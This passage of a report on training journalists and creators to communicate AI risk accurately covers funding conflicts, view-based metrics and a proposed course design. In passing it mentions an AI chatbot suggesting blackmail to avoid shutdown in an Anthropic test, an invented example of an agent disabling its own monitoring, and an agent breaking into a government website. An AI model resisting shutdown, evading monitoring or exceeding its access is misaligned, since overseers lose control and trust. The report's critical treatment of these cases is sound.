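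Afterwards, 60% of the fellows received funding, contracts or partnerships from organisations such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The organisers count this as a success, but it also gives many graduates a financial reason to stay on good terms with campaigners. The second cohort of 14 people attended a ten-week programme in San Francisco from September to November, and some were due to make content with groups such as the Center for AI Safety.

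### Researchers and volunteers

Researchers can get help from science media centres, which put journalists in touch with scientists and collect experts' comments on news stories, including some about AI. The first opened in London in 2002. These centres suit researchers who have to answer a reporter's questions the same day. Universities teach science communication at greater length, though usually as a general skill. Some journalism students learn about AI specifically from visiting trainers. Kathryn Cleary, one of the Pulitzer Center's eight trainers, has taught students at Rhodes University in South Africa to report on the human labour and data behind AI.

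Volunteers who just want to talk to friends and neighbours can read the Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*, a short guide with six pieces of advice. It recommends starting from shared values, such as wanting technology to be reliable, and replacing jargon with ordinary words, so that "AI alignment" becomes "keeping AIs under human control". It also advises volunteers to listen before they argue, admit what they don't know and offer some hope, for example by mentioning that people can write to their representatives.

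Most of this is sound, and the guide tells volunteers to avoid hyperbole. But the same paragraph exaggerates by including AIs blackmailing people among its examples of "real incidents". The best-known case comes from an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. A volunteer who repeats the guide's wording could leave a neighbour believing that a chatbot had blackmailed a real person, which adding "in a test" would prevent.

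The advice on listening also has a campaigning purpose. The guide suggests that worries about unemployment are often really about losing control of one's life, and are therefore a natural way to introduce human disempowerment. Some people will see the connection, but others are worried about paying the rent and may feel that the volunteer was only waiting for a chance to change the subject.

### Who pays, and whether it affects the work

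In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid for the story. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the Future of Life Institute, which featured in the story, was one of Tarbell's donors. NBC then added a note disclosing the connection.

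Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that fellows and their newsrooms had complete control over what they published. He found it "telling" that OpenAI had attacked the reporter's independence instead of the reporter's facts. The link didn't make the story wrong, but readers should have learned of it when the story came out, not after OpenAI complained.

The disclosure concerned one of Tarbell's smaller donors. Manifund's database lists about $26 million in grants to Tarbell between 2022 and 2026, of which the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, or 0.6%. That grant was for reporting projects by established journalists, not the fellowship, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025). Coefficient Giving, a foundation set up to manage the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave 89% of the total. Jaan Tallinn, an early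 Skype employee, gave 8%.

Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. For readers of a story about OpenAI's misconduct, that seems at least as relevant as the Future of Life Institute's grant. Tani notes that fellows have also criticised Anthropic and written some positive stories about AI, which is some evidence against favouritism. Tarbell has said that it selects fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

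Funding for AI journalism is growing. Tarbell announced in October that it would give newsrooms $10 million by the end of 2027. The first grants went to the American broadcaster NPR, which received $480,000 for a podcast called *Machine Gods* and $250,000 for coverage of AI, politics and money. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that Tarbell describes one firewall between its donors and its own work and another between itself and the newsrooms. It names anyone who gives more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Kevin Roose, one of the hosts of *Machine Gods*, said Tarbell hadn't interfered when his co-host worked with it before, though Roose now benefits from its money.

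A firewall can stop a donor from changing a story, but donors still influence which stories get written. If a foundation pays for ten reporters to investigate AI companies, the public will read more about AI companies and perhaps less about something else, even if every article is fair. This is a form of emphasis framing, and disclosure only partly deals with it, because readers can't learn the overall mix of coverage from a note under one article. Tani, who works at Semafor, thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor itself had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

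Newsrooms that refuse such money may not find a funder with fewer conflicts of interest. OpenAI also funds journalism, and in July it renewed a $5 million commitment to local news, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). The Washington Post disclosed in its report on the Berkeley gathering that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.

That report includes several criticisms of the creators' backers. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, was among those who blamed inflammatory rhetoric after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. An online account in the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but that does not establish what caused the attack. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit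 that promotes fair and accountable AI, thinks money from both camps has polarised policymakers and drawn attention away from civil rights. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, by contrast with Sacks, fears that many safety advocates are too close to AI companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

Hank Green, whose science channel SciShow carried an episode sponsored by ControlAI, replied that he wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions. He pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype, and said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. The sponsorship evidently didn't buy his agreement, but it gave ControlAI access to an audience that trusts him, so viewers need to know which videos ControlAI paid for.

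The Washington Post's reporters should have been more careful when they wrote, without naming a source, that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger to the entire species". That may be true of imminent danger, but readers could easily take it as a dismissal of the long-term risk, which many researchers in the 2023 survey took seriously.

### What the programmes count

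The programmes have different goals. The Pulitzer Center and Tarbell both want reporters to hold powerful institutions to account, and Tarbell also wants more coverage of AI's largest risks. Frame wants to reach people who would never read a research paper. ControlAI hopes that viewers will press politicians for new laws. All of them would presumably say accuracy matters, but none of the results in this table measures accuracy or what audiences understood.

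| Programme | Whom it trains | Length | Who pays | Results it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Fellowship | Journalists and subject specialists | About ten weeks, then nine months in a newsroom | Tarbell, mostly with Coefficient Giving's money | Placements, stories, alumni in journalism jobs |
| AI Spotlight Series | Reporters and editors | Separate sessions | Pulitzer Center | Sessions held, people trained |
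| Frame Fellowship | Video makers and other creators | Eight weeks, then ten for the second cohort | Its organisers and donors | Pieces, views, later funding |
| Guide to discussing AI risks | Volunteers | A few minutes' reading | Center for AI Safety | None |

Views are easy to measure because platforms count them automatically, but they don't measure what viewers understood. At the Berkeley event, Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, described a video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment that had flopped at first. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a word he justified with a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and said the video went on to reach 10 million views. That figure doesn't show how many viewers came away thinking that a chatbot had killed somebody.

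A more elaborate measure has the same weakness. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) estimated how many minutes people spent watching each channel and multiplied the total by three scores: how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys an important message, and how closely that message matches what the scorer wants viewers to hear, from −1 to 1. They then divided the result by the cost.

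Suppose a ten-minute video costs $2,000 to make and gets 100,000 views, and people watch a third of it on average. That comes to about 330,000 minutes. Multiplying by scores of 2, 0.5 and 1 leaves the total unchanged, so the video gets 165 adjusted minutes per dollar, which is typical of the channels they considered good. If a more lurid title brings in a million views and nothing else changes, the result rises to 1,650 minutes per dollar. A scorer could mark a video down for being false, but the formula has no separate score for truth, so a false video can still do very well if it is clear and popular.

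The results also depend heavily on disputed data. One creator's short clips had scored 18 adjusted minutes per dollar, but he calculated 389 using his own figures for viewing time and cost. Abramovitch was willing to correct errors but defended his own cost figure because it included the value of unpaid work.

People raising money have used these calculations. Mox, a San Francisco venue that later helped to present Frame, cited about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar to justify a planned fellowship for creators, and called this "remarkable efficiency". Chen, who helped to produce the ranking, also co-founded Frame, so he had an interest in showing that videos are good value.

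In *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, the creator who disputed his score proposed counting viewers' actions instead. His main example was a video from the small channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their representatives using a tool made by ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. He believed that a polished video with 1.4 million views had produced far fewer emails, apparently because asking for them wasn't its whole purpose.

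Emails are a better measure of a campaign's success than views because they are closer to its goal, but they don't show that the senders understood what they were asking for. The Siliconversations video was called *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, which exaggerates what one email can do. If exaggerated promises produce more emails, measuring success by emails will encourage exaggeration.

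The same creator had earlier suggested accuracy as a criterion, then decided that the three scores covered most of what he had in mind, though none of them measures accuracy.

Frame's organisers published five lessons from their first cohort, none of them about checking facts. The first was that fellows should make more videos, test more ideas and get feedback sooner. On YouTube or TikTok the quickest feedback is the view count, so fellows who follow this advice will find out what attracts viewers long before they find out what viewers learned. One reader of the YouTube ranking suggested putting questions in the videos, which would let creators see both.

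## Designing a training course and measuring whether it works

Counting views or job placements doesn't show organisers whether their graduates explain AI any better than they did before. Researchers have tested whether training improves science communication in general. In one of the most careful studies, a semester of training made almost no difference to what audiences thought of the speakers.

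### Courses judged by audiences and by trainees

*Assessment by Audiences Shows Little Effect of Science Communication Training* (Rubega, Burgio and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment at the University of Connecticut. Between 2016 and 2018, 29 young scientists, nearly all graduate students, took a 15-week course that required about 75 hours of work. After four weeks of theory, each trainee gave two recorded practice interviews to a journalism student, who wrote a news story from each one. The class then watched the recordings and discussed where the trainee had been unclear.

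The researchers matched each trainee with an untrained student of the same gender and first language and, where possible, from the same department. At the start and end of the semester, everyone recorded a video of up to three minutes answering the question "How does the scientific process work?" Undergraduates each watched one randomly assigned video and rated it on seven-point scales for clarity, credibility and engagement.

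The trainees' ratings rose by about a quarter of a point at most, and the untrained students' ratings rose nearly as much. The difference between the two groups averaged less than a fifth of a point, too little to attribute to the course. If the researchers had tested only the trainees, they could have reported a modest success.

The trainees also rated their own skills well above the level that audiences gave them.

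| Median rating (1–7) | Trainees' view of themselves | Audience's view of their videos |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5.60 | 4.76 |
| Engagement | 5.37 | 3.40 |
| Credibility | 5.95 | 4.30 |

This comparison is rough, because trainees rated general abilities, such as engaging the public, while audiences rated a single short talk. It is still a good reason not to judge a course by how confident trainees feel at the end.

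The experiment has other limits. Trainees had chosen to take the course. With 29 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Audiences disagreed widely even about the best and worst videos. They rated their impressions of the speaker, but nobody tested what they had understood.

Capers, Oeldorf-Hirsch and colleagues, in *What Did They Learn?*, examined transcripts of the same videos. Trainees used jargon 4.7 times per talk before the course and 3.3 times afterwards, while the untrained students hardly changed. The evidence for that fall is thin because it was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for change in one direction (p = 0.03, compared with 0.06 in the more common two-sided test). The trainees' language was no simpler overall, and there was no clear increase in stories or analogies.

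Trainees had known the question for the whole semester, yet most seemed to improvise their final answer. The teachers were "astonished" and suspected that trainees had mistaken understanding the techniques for being able to use them. Trainees may also have had too little practice, since each had only two chances to plan, give and review an interview. "Nobody masters a complex skill in six months," Robert Capers, one of the teachers, said in UConn Today's *Testing the Success of Their Communication Class, Scientists are Surprised*.

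Studies without an untrained comparison group tend to report more positive results. *How to talk about science in ways that are comprehensible and interesting?* (2025) reports on a one-day course for 44 master's students in Germany. All but one would recommend it, and they rated their own skills higher afterwards. In short recorded talks, more of them used vivid examples and explained why the subject mattered to the listener. But their use of jargon did not clearly fall, and their average sentence grew from 19 words to 21.

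Clarkson, Houghton and colleagues found in *Speaking about science* that both trainees and outside reviewers saw an improvement after a course run by graduate students at the University of Washington. That is better evidence than self-ratings alone. But the researchers compared the same people before and after the course, and untrained students in Connecticut also improved, so the course may not have caused the improvement.

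Some recent evaluations still depend on trainees' opinions. Like the Connecticut trainees, 22 of the 36 chemistry students in *Enhancing Science Communication through Deliberative Discussions on Water Contamination* felt confident about presenting science to a lay audience, and that is the paper's evidence on communication skills.

### A seven-minute video for journalists

A much shorter lesson did better on a narrower task. Berger, Kerkhof and Noske (2026), in *Improving science literacy in the newsroom*, ran an experiment with 260 German journalists. Half watched a video of about seven minutes on what to check in a study: its funding, sample, statistics, claims about cause and effect, graphs and pictures. All of them then wrote headlines for stories about scientific studies. Those who had seen the video got 64% right, compared with 36% in the other group.

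That is a large effect, and headlines matter because many people read nothing else. But the 36% doesn't show how often German journalists get headlines wrong, because the researchers picked studies that were especially easy to misinterpret, according to *Improving scientific accuracy in journalism* in PNAS Nexus. Journalists who had just watched a video about common errors were also more likely to be looking for them than they would be during their usual work.

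Berger and colleagues also found that the trained journalists flagged more possible mistakes in existing articles, which helps only if the mistakes were real. A follow-up using 268 published articles suggested that the trained journalists made fewer factual errors in their own work. The researchers call the follow-up exploratory, so it needs to be replicated.

The video may have worked better than the semester partly because a marker can check whether a headline fits a study, while "communicating well" has no agreed meaning. A course on AI risk should therefore teach specific tasks that a marker can check. None of these studies was about AI risk, so the course's organisers would still have to test whether the approach works for that subject.

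### Practising with probabilities

There is better evidence that brief training improves people's judgement of probabilities. Between 2011 and 2015, a research team called the Good Judgment Project took part in four forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The team randomly assigned volunteers to receive up to an hour of training or none, then asked them to forecast, for example, whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The trained group did 6% to 12% better every year.

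One piece of advice was to start from a comparison class by asking how often similar things have happened before. Forecasts that people explained in this way were more accurate than others, but forecasters chose which advice to follow, so the advice may not have been the cause. The volunteers were also unusually keen, as the analysis included only those who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year.

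The team measured accuracy with the Brier score. In its simplest form, the score is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if a claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The tournaments used an older version that doubles these figures. Suppose a trainee judges ten claims and seven prove true.

| Probability given to every claim | Penalty for each of the seven true claims | Penalty for each of the three false claims | Brier score |
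|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | (0.07 + 2.43) ÷ 10 = 0.25 |
| 70% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 | (0.63 + 1.47) ÷ 10 = 0.21 |

Saying 70% would have given the trainee a lower, and therefore better, score. The trainee's overconfident answers scored 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

The score also improves when people can tell strong claims from weak ones. If the trainee had given 90% to five claims that all proved true and 50% to the other five, two of which proved true, the score would have been 0.13.

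Ten claims are too few to judge anyone by. A person who is right 90% of the time in the long run has about a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer out of ten right. Trainers should add up scores over the whole course before telling someone that they are overconfident.

Communicators rarely make forecasts, but they constantly decide whether a claim is sound enough to publish. They can practise this judgement by writing down how sure they are that a source supports a claim, then checking whether it does. This won't show them how likely human extinction is, because nobody can score that forecast in time to learn from it.

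### A course in five sessions

The plan below assumes five weekly sessions of two to three hours for about a dozen people. Trainees read the theory beforehand. In each session, they attempt a task, get feedback and try again with new material. This gives them ten attempts, compared with two for the Connecticut students, though nobody has shown that ten are enough. Before the second attempt in each session, each trainee hands in a few lines of preparation, because people who know a technique may not use it unless someone asks them to.

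In the first session, each trainee gets five claims from recent AI news and writes down the probability that the original paper, post or incident report supports each one. Trainees then have 40 minutes to trace each claim to its source and check it, using the editing procedure for press releases and articles. The trainer shows them the sentence that settles each claim and calculates their Brier scores. About half the claims should be sound, including some frightening ones, because a set of only false claims would teach trainees to reject everything.

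Some trainees will probably stop checking when they find a second article that repeats the first. For example, someone checking how long Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic might have trusted Fortune's headline without reading the story.

The second session is on headlines. Trainees read a one-page study summary with a misleading headline and have ten minutes to write a better headline. Another trainee, who has not seen the summary, reads only the new headline and writes down what they think the researchers found. The writer can then see what a reader would get wrong.

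A common mistake when correcting exaggeration is to leave out the result. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* criticises the headline "Fresh fruit prevents cardiovascular diseases and death" and suggests "Cohort study examines the association between fruit consumption and cardiovascular events". The replacement is accurate but doesn't say what the study found. "People who eat more fresh fruit have less heart disease, study finds" would be more useful and still makes no claim about cause. "Researchers examine AI agents in a simulated office" has the same fault as a headline for the invented study in which an agent switched off its monitoring. "AI agent disabled its monitoring in 12 of 1,000 extreme tests" would be better because it reports the result.

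In the third session, trainees turn a forecast into one sentence for radio. The trainer might give them this invented example: the median estimate of 40 forecasters is a 15% chance that, without new regulation, an AI agent will cause a power cut affecting at least a million people before 2030. A partner hears the sentence once, then writes down the event, the date, the condition, the probability and whose estimate it was. If the partner leaves out any of these or gets one wrong, the trainee rewrites that part of the sentence.

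"Experts warn AI could black out cities by 2030" would leave out the probability, the condition and who made the forecast. Trainees who try to avoid this may add so many qualifications that their partner remembers none of them. A reasonable version is "Forecasters estimate about a one-in-seven chance that, without new regulation, AI will cut power to a million people before 2030."

The fourth session is a three-minute recorded interview. The trainer draws a card to decide whether to play a hostile host, who might open with "This is all just marketing, isn't it?", or an excitable one, who asks "So how long have we got?" The group then watches the recording, and a listener who was out of the room during the interview says what they took from it. Afterwards, the trainee is interviewed by the other kind of host.

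Trainees may match the host's mood. With an excitable host they may make predictions they don't believe, and with a hostile one they may call the risk tiny to seem reasonable. The same answer works for both hosts: "Nobody can measure that risk yet, and experts disagree about it. But in June an AI agent broke into a government website in Australia, and the government didn't find out until September."

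Trainers should comment on delivery separately from accuracy, because an engaging speaker can still be wrong. Capers and colleagues found that audiences rated speakers who smiled more and varied their tone as clearer and more credible, though smiling may not have caused the higher ratings.

Trainees can practise with a chatbot between sessions. In *LLMs as Science Journalists*, Alshomary, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to interview researchers about their papers. Computer science PhD students had a ten-minute conversation with one of these models and another with a general-purpose model, and wrote a summary for the public after each. Most preferred the model trained as a journalist, partly because it prompted them to put their work in context. Their preference doesn't show that readers would have understood the summaries better.

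The way Alshomary and colleagues trained these models is also a problem. They based the practice conversations on university press releases, which they treated as examples of good communication. They selected releases for plain language, scientific context and discussion of the effects on society, but not for accuracy, even though such releases often exaggerate. They then trained the models to ask more about social impact. That is a fair question, but it tempts people to promise too much, so trainees should practise answering it with "We don't know yet."

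The last session recreates a breaking story from dated documents, so that trainees see only what was public at each moment. For Coxon's resignation, they would start with his posts, then receive his colleagues' replies after 20 minutes and his Axios interview after an hour. They would write a 100-word statement within the first half-hour and update it after reading the interview. Trainees then repeat the exercise with the Medicare breach.

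For feedback, the group goes through the first statement sentence by sentence and asks how the writer knew each thing at the time. A guess counts as a mistake, even if later documents confirm it. Some trainees will fill gaps with whatever seems plausible, and others will wait for certainty and publish nothing. Trainers should also look for people who quietly change their first statement instead of correcting it openly.

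### Marking exaggeration and understatement

The marking sheet below adds one question, on missing context, to the five used to identify sensational framing. A marker compares the trainee's text with its source and scores each cell 0 (fits the source), 1 (slightly misleading) or 2 (likely to leave a reader with a false belief). The examples are about dangers, but the sheet also works for promised benefits.

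| Question | Exaggerates the danger | Understates the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "May happen" becomes "will happen". | A 10% chance of disaster becomes "remote". |
| Severity | A fault in one model becomes a fault in all AI. | A break-in becomes "access". |
| Closeness in time | The writer adds a date that the source doesn't give. | The writer drops an early date that the source does give. |
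| Certainty | A correlation becomes a cause. | "No evidence of harm" becomes "no harm". |
| Intentions | The system gains a motive that nobody has shown. | The writer omits a plan recorded in the system's written reasoning. |
| Missing context | Readers aren't told that the test was a simulation. | Readers aren't told that the safeguards failed. |

Markers should total the two columns separately. If they subtracted one from the other, a text that exaggerated a danger's likelihood and played down its severity could get a perfect score despite misleading readers about both.

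The understated account of the Medicare breach shows why the sheet needs both columns. It would score 0 for exaggeration but might score 5 out of 12 for understatement, with 2 for severity, 2 for certainty and 1 for leaving out the delay.

Markers can judge claims about cause and effect by the rule that Adams and colleagues used in their trial of press releases, which allows strong wording for experiments and cautious wording for correlations. They can also use it to correct understatement, such as writing that a video "may be linked to" better headlines when the evidence comes from a randomised trial.

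Two people should mark each text without discussing it or knowing who wrote it. They can measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose the markers read 50 texts and each says that 20 of them exaggerate. They agree that 15 exaggerate and 25 don't, so their observed agreement is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Since each says "exaggerates" 40% of the time, they would agree by chance in 52% of cases (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48, or about 0.58, which researchers usually call moderate.

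Raw agreement can be misleading when exaggeration is rare. If each marker found two exaggerated texts among the 50, with no overlap, they would agree on 46 texts, or 92%. Kappa would be slightly below zero, because they never agreed that any text was exaggerated.

A shorter sheet is probably easier to apply consistently. *The association between quality measures of medical university press releases* reports only moderate agreement between coders and suggests that this was partly because the codebooks were long. The markers should first try the sheet on about 20 old texts and reword any question they answer differently. They should calculate kappa before discussing their differences, because discussion would inflate it.

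### Testing the course

Suppose 60 people apply for a course that takes 30 at a time. The organisers can randomly choose 30 to start in January and put the others on a waiting list. Everyone gets a place eventually, which makes the delay easier to accept, and the waiting group shows how much people improve without the course. *Teaching Brazilian journalism students about evidence-based health care* describes a trial that used this design for a short course on medical evidence.

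Programmes that reject most applicants can choose participants by lottery from the strongest ones. If the Frame Fellowship's organisers had drawn their first 11 fellows at random from the best 30 applications, they would have had 19 similar applicants to compare with the fellows.

| Time | January group | Waiting group |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | First test | First test |
| January to February | Course | No course |
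| March | Second test | Second test |
| September | Third test | Third test |
| October | No further training | Course |

The waiting group must wait until October for its training because the third test would otherwise include no untrained people. Organisers who find that too long can train the group in April and still measure the immediate effect, but not how much of it lasts.

For each test, participants write a 200-word news item and give a three-minute interview about a study or incident that the course didn't cover. Everyone gets the same source material and time to prepare. The organisers then recruit members of the public, who each read or watch one randomly chosen piece without knowing whether the participant has taken the course. Afterwards, they answer questions that measure their understanding, the accuracy of their beliefs and their trust.

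The marking sheet is a separate check on the text. Audiences are the right judges of whether they understood a piece, but they can't easily tell whether it was true. *How to talk about science in ways that are comprehensible and interesting?* gives the example of Amy Cuddy's TED talk on "power posing", which had more than 74 million views by June 2025 although researchers consider its main idea highly questionable. Higher trust is therefore a good result only if the pieces are also accurate.

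The organisers need many trainees as well as many readers. If 20 people read each of the 60 news items, there are 1,200 readers, but their answers are not fully independent because people who read the same item tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of readers by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of readers per item and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that depends on which item people read.

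If ρ is 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so 1,200 readers are equivalent to about 615 independent ones. By the usual rule of thumb for sample size, the test could then reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.23. With the same number of trainees, adding readers would never bring that below about 0.16, so detecting a smaller effect would require more trainees. Small programmes could reach the number needed by running the same test and combining their results.

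The organisers should count people who drop out in the group the lottery assigned them to, and should still try to test them. Otherwise, a course that drove away its weakest students would seem to have improved the rest. The organisers should also choose their main outcome before the first test, because with three tests and several questions in each, at least one result will probably improve by chance.

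For working journalists and video makers, the September test should include published work, because journalists may leave a course intending to change how they work and then not do it. In *Science Training for Political Reporters*, most reporters said after a two-and-a-half-day boot camp that they would try to use more scientific material, and the researchers checked their published stories to see whether their reporting had changed. Markers on an AI course could compare each participant's last five pieces about AI with the sources for those pieces. They should score headlines separately, because editors may have written them.

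A charity training 12 volunteers can't run a trial like this, but it can ask them to write about one incident before the course and another afterwards, with half the group taking the two incidents in the opposite order. Someone then removes the names and dates, shuffles the texts and gives them to two outside markers. If the later texts are better, the charity will know that its volunteers have improved, but not whether the course or just practice was responsible.
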